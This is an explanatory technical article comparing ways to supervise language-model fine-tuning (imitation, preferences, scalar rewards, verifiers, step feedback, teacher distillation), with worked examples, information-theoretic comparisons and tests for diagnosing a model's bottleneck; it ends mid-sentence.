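# Choosing how to supervise a language model in fine-tuning: example answers, comparisons, scores, checkers, step feedback or a teacher's predictions

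## What is a supervision interface, and what is a behavioural bottleneck?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge but does not make it a usable assistant. For example, a pretrained model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with more questions about capitals, because a list of such questions is plausible text (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers therefore train the model further, in a stage called fine-tuning or post-training.

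Fine-tuning needs a signal about what a better answer looks like. People can write answers for the model to copy, compare two of its answers, or give one answer a score. A program can check the final result, a reader can mark the working line by line, and a stronger model can supply its own predictions as a target. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term supervision interface for the form in which a learning signal attaches to a given set of model states or outputs. They distinguish this from where the outputs came from (trajectory provenance) and how training affects behaviour (functional role). The familiar names of methods tend to combine these. "Reinforcement learning from human feedback", for instance, implies a source of outputs as well as a kind of signal.

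### The model as a policy

Given a prompt $x$, a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability to an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_{<2})\,\cdots\,\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$.

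Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding its actions, has terms that also describe how a language model generates text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. A policy is a rule that turns each state into a probability distribution over actions, so a language model is a policy. One complete output sampled from it is a rollout, or trajectory.

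Each sampled token joins the prefix and becomes part of the next state, so an early mistake changes the context in which the model produces every later token. Lambert points out, however, that most fine-tuning from human feedback ignores this sequence when assigning reward and treats the whole answer as a single action that receives a single number. Much of the difference between interfaces is in how they use that number to correct hundreds of tokens.

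Off-policy training updates the model on outputs that the current model did not generate, such as human demonstrations, another model's solutions, or answers from an earlier checkpoint. On-policy training updates it on fresh rollouts from the current model. Zhao and colleagues make this their main dividing line because it determines which states the model trains on. Off-policy data can contain behaviour that the model would rarely produce on its own, while on-policy data contains the mistakes it makes after its own prefixes. A curated set of good answers may not include those prefixes.

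Whether the training data is on-policy or off-policy does not determine the interface. For example, a program that checks answers can filter a stored, off-policy dataset or grade new rollouts as the model generates them.

### Six interfaces and their formulas

Token imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, takes example answers from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

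Training on an example makes each of its tokens more probable given the tokens before it. The formula does not use outputs the model would have written itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same gradient arises from reinforcement learning with an odd reward, which is $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for an output that matches the example exactly and zero for any other output. A correct answer in different words therefore gets zero reward, and the reward for an exact match is larger when the model gives the example a lower probability.

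A pairwise preference says which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The standard way to turn such judgements into mathematics is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the gap between the scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

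Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, so comparisons fix only relative quality. Developers can fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, or they can skip that step with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the usual objective of raising reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. "Close" here means a small Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and a constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The best policy under that objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and since both answers share the prompt, that awkward term cancels in the comparison.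 Let $g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the amount by which training has raised an answer's log-probability above its value under the reference model. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Its gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

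A scalar reward is a number $R(x,y)$ for a whole answer, from a person or from a learned reward model. Training samples answers from the model and follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

In practice a raw score is hard to use, because 0.6 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples $G$ answers to the same prompt and replaces each reward by its standing in the group, the advantage:

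$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. All tokens of answer $i$ receive the same $\hat{A}_i$. The full objective also clips large updates and penalises distance from a reference model. GRPO uses the group average as its baseline, while the older algorithm PPO trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate one.

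A verifier decides whether an answer is correct: a test suite for code, a proof checker for formal mathematics, or a comparison with a known result. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes the reward for a reference answer $a$ as

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is equivalent to } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and feeds it into GRPO's advantage. If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, a little algebra gives each correct answer $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With one success among eight, that is about 2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. When all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are all zero.

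Process feedback attaches judgements to steps. If $\tilde{r}_j$ is the score of step $j$, normalised against all step scores in the group, *DeepSeekMath* gives a token at position $t$ the sum of the scores for its own step and every later one:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{j:\ \text{end}(j)\,\ge\,t} \tilde{r}_j$$

The scores usually come from a process reward model, a network trained on step labels. Lambert distinguishes this from an outcome reward model, which is trained only on labels for the final answer but can still output a number after every token. A model can therefore produce fine-grained scores even if nobody judged the steps.

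Teacher targets, in the version that works on the student's own rollouts, use another model $\pi_T$ and minimise the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

This is on-policy distillation. Lambert describes a common shortcut that considers only the token the student sampled and uses $\log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$ as its advantage, with both probabilities conditional on the same prefix. Teachers can also supply finished answers for the student to copy. This uses the SFT loss and differs from ordinary SFT only in who wrote the answers.

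### One wrong solution under each interface

Suppose a model is asked to solve a word problem. A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pens and 5 boxes of 36 pencils, throws away 20 broken ones and gives half of the rest to its pupils. Four teachers take 9 items each from the other half. The school sells what remains at 3 dollars apiece and pays a bill of 200 dollars from the proceeds. How much money is left? The correct answer is 148 dollars, but the model writes the ten steps below and adds wrongly at step three. The last three columns give the step marks under three labelling conventions.

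| Step | What the model wrote | Correct value | Marks stop at first error | All later steps count as wrong | Each step judged on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 24 = 144 pens | 144 | + | + | + |
| 2 | 5 × 36 = 180 pencils | 180 | + | + | + |
| 3 | 144 + 180 = 314 items | 324 | − | − | − |
| 4 | 314 − 20 = 294 unbroken | 304 | none | − | + |
| 5 | 294 ÷ 2 = 147 kept | 152 | none | − | + |
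| 6 | 4 × 9 = 36 for teachers | 36 | none | − | + |
| 7 | 147 − 36 = 111 to sell | 116 | none | − | + |
| 8 | 111 × 3 = 333 dollars | 348 | none | − | + |
| 9 | 333 − 200 = 133 dollars | 148 | none | − | + |
| 10 | The answer is 133 | 148 | none | − | + |

Token imitation needs a reference solution and raises the probability of its tokens. It records nothing about this attempt. If the reference begins with the same two lines as the attempt, "324" gains probability after "144 + 180 =", and "314" loses some because probabilities at one position sum to one. If the reference subtracts the broken items before adding, the model gets no correction at the place where it went wrong. If someone added the faulty solution to the dataset, SFT would reinforce all ten lines, including the mistake.

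A preference label requires a second answer. If the faulty solution is paired with one that ends in 148, the label records only that the faulty one was rejected. DPO then lowers the probability of the whole rejected solution, including step six, which is correct regardless of step three. However, if the two solutions are identical through step two, the gradient contributions of those shared steps cancel exactly, and the contrast begins at the sum. Pairs that happen to diverge late can therefore locate an error. A pair of wrong solutions can also receive a valid label, because the judge only has to find one better than the other, but the label doesn't show that both are wrong.

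Under a scalar reward, the record might be a score of 0.4. If the solution's group has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its advantage is −1, and every token in it receives that −1. A reward model might score this solution above a completely muddled one because nine of its ten lines are sensible, but that depends on the reward model, and nobody can recover the reason from the score.

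The verifier compares 133 with 148 and returns 0. A solution whose only mistake is at step ten would also get 0, and so would a page of nonsense. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) note in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that checking final answers also gives full credit to solutions that reach the right result by wrong reasoning.

Step marks locate the mistake, but what they record about steps four to ten depends on the labelling convention. Lightman and colleagues had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral, and supervised their reward model only up to the first incorrect step. They did this partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels fair. Both kinds of label then give the same information about a correct solution, and both show that an incorrect solution contains a mistake, but only step labels show where it is. *AutoPRM* (2024) instead marks everything after the first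 significant error as incorrect. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) does the same. Under its formal definition, any incorrect step implies a wrong final answer and a solution with only correct steps implies a right one, which excludes cases where two errors cancel out. *BioPRM* (2026), on laboratory protocols, holds that an upstream error does not automatically make an unchanged later step wrong, which fits step six here very well. Conventions can also differ on which step counts as the first error. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first unjustified step in a proof, whereas the benchmark ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution.

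The convention matters once the marks enter an update, because marks that locate an error can still produce an update that doesn't target it. Score a plus as 1 and a minus as 0, and suppose that half of all marks in the group are positive, so that they become +1 and −1 after normalisation. *DeepSeekMath* sums the normalised marks from each step onward. If marking stops at the first error, step one gets +1, step two 0 and step three −1, which is roughly the desired result. If all later steps count as wrong, step three gets −8, but step two, which is correct, gets −7 and the wrong last line only −1. If each step is marked on its own, the faulty addition in step three gets +6, because the seven steps after it are marked positive, and training would reinforce the error. If nine marks in ten were positive, that sum would instead be about −0.7.

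Teacher targets give a record at every token. If each number is one token, and the student gave "314" a probability of 0.55 where the teacher gives it 0.01, the log-probability gap there is about −4.0. Over steps one and two, the gap stays near zero. The full divergence also includes the token the teacher favours there, presumably "324", so it indicates a replacement as well as the disagreement. After the slip, the teacher's predictions are conditioned on the student's prefix, including 314. The teacher may put most of its probability on 294 at step four, which is the correct subtraction from 314, and then the gap closes again. Or it may favour a phrase that goes back and corrects the sum. The record measures disagreement with the teacher rather than correctness, so it would not show the slip if the teacher were prone to the same one.

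For the same attempt, the record can therefore range from nothing to a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary at each position. How many bits each kind of label carries is a separate calculation. A label with more bits isn't necessarily more useful, because its usefulness depends on why the model fails.

### Behavioural bottlenecks

A behavioural bottleneck is the reason a model fails at a task. Zhao and colleagues distinguish three such reasons: the model does not reach useful behaviour, it chooses poorly among behaviours already within reach, or it loses useful behaviour from one training stage to the next. When comparing interfaces, it helps to add a fourth reason, that the available signal cannot show where the errors are.

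To say what "within reach" means, the survey needs a threshold, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of its generation that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over the prompts of interest. The effective support is the set of state-action pairs above a chosen level $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{E}_\epsilon(\pi) = \{(s,a) : d^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \epsilon\}$$

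A pair can fall outside because the model seldom reaches the state or because it seldom takes the action once there. In the school problem, the first happens when the model never starts to total the items, and the second when it reaches "144 + 180 =" but almost never continues with 324.

Good behaviour that the model never reaches lies outside this set. Grading rollouts cannot help much, because there are no good rollouts to reward. The survey uses "support expansion" for training that brings new pairs into the set. Demonstrations from outside are the obvious way to do this, but hints and scaffolding during sampling can also work.

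Sometimes a model can produce a good behaviour but rarely does. The remedy is policy reshaping, which moves probability among behaviours already available to the model. Whether a behaviour counts as rare or out of reach depends partly on how many answers are sampled. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question. If a correct solution has probability 0.1, a group of 64 almost always contains at least one, but at 0.001 only about six groups in a hundred do. In the remaining groups, a verifier scores every answer zero. With a hundred times as many samples, almost every group would contain a correct solution, and the behaviour would count as rare rather than out of reach.

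An error that cannot be located is a different kind of bottleneck because it depends on both the model and the signal. For example, a model's long solutions may all fail, each because of one small slip in a different place. The model reaches nearly all the right states and takes nearly all the right actions, but a verdict on the final answer penalises the correct steps along with the slip. Marking each step instead may remove the bottleneck without any change in the model. By contrast, finer marking alone does not make behaviour outside the effective support available. Zhao and colleagues classify step-level feedback as reshaping and say it assigns blame more densely, but they do not list this bottleneck separately.

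The last case is good behaviour lost in later training. For example, a model might learn to solve word problems, then be trained in a stage that rewards short, agreeable replies, and afterwards leave out the working it needed to solve them. The survey's term for this loss is support attrition, defined as the set of pairs in $\mathcal{E}_\epsilon(\pi_0) \setminus \mathcal{E}_\epsilon(\pi_1)$, where $\pi_0$ is the model before the stage and $\pi_1$ the model after it. Work to prevent such losses, or to transfer a behaviour to a smaller or cheaper model, counts as behavioural consolidation.

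Which of these categories a method falls into depends on the situation. SFT expands the support of a model that has never seen a certain kind of solution, but only reshapes the output distribution of a model that already produces it occasionally. A single run can do both while causing attrition elsewhere. Identifying a given model's bottleneck requires separate tests.

### The open question

Developers can use all these interfaces, but according to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, there is little systematic knowledge of which is most informative for which bottleneck once training has access to the relevant trajectories. They ask when copying tokens is enough, when a preference gives the model more information, and when a scalar reward is too weak compared with a verifier or step feedback. They also ask when a teacher's targets should supplement or replace an evaluation, and whether training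 can combine interfaces or change them from stage to stage.

The condition about trajectories matters a great deal. If a team finds that GRPO on a model's own rollouts beats SFT on human solutions, the gain could come from the interface or from the source of the outputs, because both differ between the runs. The survey therefore calls for experiments that vary only the interface and hold the bottleneck and the source of the outputs as fixed as possible. *DeepSeekMath* had already classified methods in a compatible way, by data source, reward function and the coefficient each method puts on a token's gradient. Its table includes two versions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the sampled answers that pass a check. One version samples from a frozen starting model and the other from the model as it trains. Comparing them varies the source while keeping the interface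 constant, which is the reverse of what the survey calls for.

Holding the source fixed is hard. Imitating the ten-step solution would teach the mistake, so SFT on the model's own rollouts needs a verifier or a teacher to select the good ones or repair the bad ones. Preferences raise a similar difficulty. *DeepSeekMath* builds pairs for DPO from a checker's verdicts, so the comparisons contain no judgement that the checker had not already made. An experiment can hold the underlying judgement constant and change only its form, or it can allow each interface the richer judgement it can express. These two designs address different questions, which may well have different answers.

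The survey does not settle them by experiment. Zhao and colleagues present their framework as a way to compare methods, not as a standard measuring scheme or a full theory of mechanism. They selected literature to develop concepts and did not aim for exhaustive coverage. Their classification of preference optimisation as "usually reshaping" is an interpretation of published work and can be wrong for a particular model and dataset. The same caution applies to effective support, which they define over states and actions, while the empirical proxies they cite work at the coarser level of whole answers.

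## How much information does each kind of supervision carry?

The simplest way to compare supervision interfaces is to count the bits in their labels. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label that takes its $i$-th value with probability $p_i$ carries, on average,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

bits, and the name for this average is entropy. It peaks when every value is equally likely, so a label with $n$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. That ceiling depends only on the form of the label, which makes it easy to compute for the ten-step solution that ended in 133 dollars.

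### Counting bits in the ten-step example

| Label | Possible values | Upper bound in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a second answer | 2 | 1 |
| Rating on a five-point scale | 5 | 2.3 |
| Check of the final answer, model passes 50% of the time | 2 | 1 |
| Check of the final answer, model passes 1% of the time | 2 | 0.08 |
| Ten step marks, each step judged on its own | 1,024 | 10 |
| Ten step marks, stopping at the first error | 11 | 3.5 |

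Supervision can carry much less information than these upper limits. Ten step marks carry ten bits only if each step is as likely to be wrong as right. Suppose instead that the model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and that any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The ten marks then carry about 2.9 bits in total. The final answer is right about 60% of the time, so checking it gives 0.97 bits, roughly a third of what the ten marks give. Similarly, ratings from someone who gives nearly everything a four carry far less than 2.3 bits each. Whether people rate as reliably as they compare is a separate, empirical question.

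The amount of information in a check of the final answer depends on the model's pass rate. The entropy is 0.47 bits per attempt at a 10% pass rate and 0.08 bits at 1%. The 0.08 figure is an average over successes, which carry 6.6 bits each but occur about once in a hundred attempts, and failures, which carry about 0.01 bits each. At a 99% pass rate the entropy is also 0.08 bits, because failures are then the rare, informative result.

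GRPO loses more information because a group whose answers all fail or all pass gives no learning signal. With eight attempts at a 1% pass rate, the chance that all eight fail is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. At a 50% pass rate, fewer than one group in a hundred has answers that all fail or all pass.

### Bits per episode and bits per token

Token targets are different because their number grows with the length of the answer. John Schulman sets out the contrast in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines. Language-model datasets typically have a log-loss (the model's average surprise at each token) of around 1 bit per token. A 150-token solution to the school problem would therefore carry roughly 150 bits, compared with at most one for a check of its answer. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), by Kevin Lu, also from Thinking Machines, applies the same count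 to a teacher that grades every token of the student's own rollout. The bits grow with the number of tokens, whereas reinforcement learning supplies a fixed number per episode (one rollout with its reward).

Schulman's argument for the fixed number is short. A basic policy-gradient update is a product of two things, the gradient of the rollout's log-probability and the advantage. Given the current model and its training history, the text the model samples does not depend on the reward function. Only the advantage does. Whatever the update conveys about the reward function therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the advantage:

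$$I(\text{update};\, R \mid \text{history}) \;\le\; H(\text{advantage}) \;\le\; \log_2 B$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another, and $B$ is the number of distinct values the advantage can take. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the model or the length of the rollout. If the model never earns a reward, the advantage is always zero, so its entropy is zero and the model learns nothing.

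One of Schulman's experiments used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 samples each, which gives about 320,000 bits for the whole run at one bit per sample. At a 1% pass rate, the same samples would carry at most about 26,000 bits. Because the total was so small, Schulman expected reinforcement learning to need very few trainable parameters, and the results supported this. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. Its smallest standard form, with about 3 million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter model, matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on maths.

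Schulman acknowledges two limits to the count. The bits in a token target measure the information needed to memorise the text, which is more than a model needs to do better on new problems. The one-bit figure may also apply only to policy gradients, because other reinforcement learning algorithms, such as those that train the model to predict its surroundings, could extract more information from each episode.

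The comparison looks worse for reinforcement learning when computation is taken into account. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, calculates learning per unit of computation by multiplying samples per unit of computation by bits per sample, and finds reinforcement learning behind on both for most of training. Reinforcement learning still works, which *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls puzzling because a rollout of hundreds of thousands of tokens may end in a single pass or fail.

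### Thirteen parameters

One reply, developed in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), is that most of the bits in an example answer have nothing to do with the task. Nothing in the answer marks which of its features matter. The reference solution to the school problem contains the sum 324, but also a choice between "kept" and "left over", a layout, and an order for subtracting the broken items. SFT treats all of these as equally worth storing. In reinforcement learning, the only relevant information is the reward, which carries at most $k \cdot H(R)$ bits for $k$ samples of a prompt, but this information comes separated from the noise. Features that affect the reward correlate with it, and over many samples those correlations add up while the effects of incidental wording cancel out.

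If that is right, reinforcement learning should have its largest advantage when the model has almost no room to store anything. To test this, Morris and colleagues built an add-on smaller than LoRA allows. It changes a frozen weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a factorisation of $W$, the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Layers can share the same $v_i$, so the total can fall to a handful. Thirteen such numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is about what one 200-token example answer carries at a bit per token.

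They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and chose the best learning rate for each update size. Before this training, the model scored 76%.

| Trainable parameters | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

The result fits the argument but does not isolate the effect of the interface, because the source of the outputs also changed. The SFT runs copied answers from outside, while GRPO used the model's own rollouts, and Morris and colleagues note that SFT on a model's own outputs may behave differently. The size of the gain is also uncertain. They elsewhere quote a GSM8K score of 88.2% from earlier work for the same untrained model, which suggests that part of the 15-point improvement may have come from putting answers in the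 form the checker expected. When they trained on harder problems, however, training 13 parameters raised the average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full training. That comparison did not include SFT runs.

All the evidence comes from mathematics. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to perform equally well, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They also suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge, and that training changed only its style, for instance towards longer answers. That would make this a case of policy reshaping, in the vocabulary of bottlenecks. We can learn little from a 208-bit update about how to teach a model something it cannot do at all.

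### Information about the intended reward

A better measure than label entropy is how much a label reduces uncertainty about what the person wants. Work on robots that infer a person's goals supplies one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. For a comparison the set holds two behaviours. For a demonstration it holds every behaviour the person could have shown. The person chooses with probability

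$$p(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where $r$ is the intended reward and $\beta$ measures rationality. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always picks the best option. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO.) If $b(r)$ is the learner's current belief about the reward, the expected information gain of a query is

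$$\mathbb{E}_{r,c}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(c \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} p(c \mid r')\, b(r')}\right]$$

A small example shows how this differs from counting label bits. Suppose a user is equally likely to want full working or a bare answer, and values the preferred style one unit more than the other. The learner shows one answer of each style. If $\beta = 2.2$, the user picks the preferred style 90% of the time, and the comparison yields 0.53 bits about the goal. If $\beta = 0.2$, it yields less than 0.01 bits. If the learner instead shows two equally good answers in the same style, the user chooses at random, so the label has one bit of entropy but carries no information about the goal.

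The formula lets a learner pick the next type of feedback, and it can account for the effort or expense of each type. Jeon and colleagues illustrated this with eight gridworlds, simple maps of 25 by 25 cells on which an agent moves from cell to cell. Four maps were used for queries and four for testing. The reward was a weighted sum of each cell's red, green and blue values, and the learner had to estimate the three weights. One learner could request only demonstrations, another only comparisons, and a third could choose between them over ten rounds. Averaged over 50 true rewards, demonstrations removed most of the uncertainty at first and then stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly but kept refining the estimate. The learner that could choose ended with lower regret (reward lost by acting on the estimate) than the one limited to demonstrations, and it got there in fewer rounds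 than the one limited to comparisons.

The experiment simulated people who made no errors, and it discarded every candidate reward that contradicted an answer. Instead of using the information-gain formula, it chose the query expected to leave the fewest candidates, judging comparisons by their worst case and demonstrations by their average case. It also counted queries, though writing a demonstration usually takes more effort than choosing between two options.

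An error-free demonstration implies that its path is at least as good as every other path from the same start, which gives many inequalities at once, while a comparison gives only one. But demonstrations concern only the best paths and never rank two mediocre ones. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found the same reversal as the number of queries grows. In their example, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards after five queries. They proved that with unlimited queries, comparisons leave a strictly smaller set than demonstrations do. However, the choice of pairs matters a great deal. In a maze with lava, random comparisons gave less information than emergency stops did, because two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched the lava.

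Human error can reverse the early advantage of demonstrations. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) computed the information gain of the best available query of each type, assuming the person had the same rationality level $\beta$ for every type. Comparisons were more informative when $\beta$ was low, meaning the person made more errors, and demonstrations were more informative when $\beta$ was high.

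They also built a toy example that shows why. The true reward concerns one of several possible topics, and on each topic the person wants either one thing or its opposite. A few options are extreme and reveal the preference clearly, while many more are cautious and reveal little. A careful demonstrator tends to pick a revealing option. An erratic one usually lands on a cautious option, which a comparison prevents by offering only the two extremes. But a comparison may concern the wrong topic, and then the answer is uninformative. With the values they chose, the ranking switched sharply at around $\beta = 1$. When there is only one topic, comparisons are more informative at every $\beta$. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that starting with demonstrations and finishing with comparisons is not reliable as a fixed rule.

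The learner has to assume a value of $\beta$, and overestimating it is usually more harmful than underestimating it. If a person makes a poor choice, the probability that the learner assigns to that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises, so a learner that assumes too high a value may rule out the true reward after one mistake. Assuming too low a value mostly makes the learner more cautious than necessary. In a study with seven people and a deliberately awkward interface for demonstrations, estimating $\beta$ from each person's earlier answers improved learning from demonstrations, and helped most when the learner could choose between the two types of feedback.

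These rankings may not carry over to language models. The learners in these experiments estimate a reward and have access to the alternatives the person passed over. SFT doesn't estimate a reward, so it may not extract the information that makes a demonstration so valuable in a gridworld.

### What unlimited data leaves open

Some uncertainty about the true reward remains however many labels a developer collects. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a data source as a function of the true reward, so if two rewards would generate exactly the same data, no amount of it can distinguish them. They work out which changes to the reward would leave each source's data unchanged.

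Demonstrations from a perfect expert show which actions are best in the states the expert visits. They do not show how much worse the other actions are, and they reveal little about the reward in states the expert never enters. Demonstrations from a slightly random expert reveal more, because how often the expert takes each worse action indicates how bad it is.

Noise likewise makes comparisons more informative. If people always chose the better of two answers, even unlimited comparisons would only rank the answers, without showing how much better one is than another. But if people err more often when the answers are close in quality, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the rate of disagreement on a pair measures the gap. This requires the errors to have exactly the assumed form, and each pair to be judged enough times to estimate the rate.

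Exact scores for whole trajectories have a different blind spot. They cannot detect potential shaping, which replaces a reward $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state after action $a$ in state $s$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, with zero at the start and end. Whatever this adds on entering a state, it takes away on leaving. In the school problem, one reward function might pay five extra points for reaching 324 at step three and deduct them at step four. Ignoring discounting, every complete solution keeps its old total. Scores for complete solutions therefore cannot determine how much of the credit belongs to step three, even if they are exact and there is no limit on their number. Comparisons of whole solutions share this blind spot. Comparisons of fragments do not: with the assumed kind of noise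 and unlimited data, they identify the reward of every possible step.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and colleagues show that most sources are sufficient for finding the best policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are random, because knowing that A beats B and B beats C does not show whether getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C. The size of reward gaps also matters when fine-tuning penalizes drift from a reference model, because doubling every reward preserves the ranking but changes the best policy.

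A reward that is adequate in one environment can also fail in another, and Larian and colleagues prove that more feedback from the first environment does not always fix this. All these results describe what one could learn from the data in principle. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much information a dataset of a given size contains, the question that matters most to a developer with a labelling budget.

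### Information the optimiser can use

In the school problem, the developer knows that the answer is 148, so a verifier gives the developer no information about the intended reward, and its value would be zero by Jeon and colleagues' measure. But the model lacks a reliable way to produce 148. Information about the goal is therefore separate from information that helps an optimiser change the model, and an interface can provide a lot of one and little of the other.

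When every answer in a GRPO group fails, the update discards eight correct verdicts. Summing the step marks could reinforce the faulty addition. In both cases, a different update rule could recover some of the information in the labels.

Lu, at Thinking Machines, kept the goal fixed and changed the form of the training signal. He first trained an 8-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning on maths problems, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. With distillation, the copy reached the teacher's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, in under 10 gradient steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Lu estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because it also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches.

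The second run was faster because the teacher's predictions contained the outcome of a long search, in a form that gradient steps could absorb quickly. The predictions added no new facts about which answers were right. Whatever the teacher had learned in training came from the earlier rewards, and by the data processing inequality no computation can add information to the data it starts from. The comparison leaves out the search itself, which had to be done before there was a teacher. Even so, the saving in steps was only about tenfold, while counting bits would suggest a thousandfold saving for rollouts of a few thousand tokens.

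## How can one tell which bottleneck a model has?

A low benchmark score does not show why a model fails. Suppose two models each score 10% on a set of word problems. One solves every problem in about one attempt out of ten. The other always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. The first model can already produce the solutions but rarely does, while the second can't produce most of them. Several tests can distinguish such cases, though each can mislead in its own way.

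### Pass@k at small and large k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. For the first model above, pass@1 is 10% and pass@64 is about 99.9%. For the second, both are 10%.

Drawing exactly $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use the standard remedy, which is to draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

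$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all $k$-answer subsets that contain no correct answer. If 4 of 256 attempts are correct, the estimate of pass@1 is 1.6%. For $k = 64$ the fraction is

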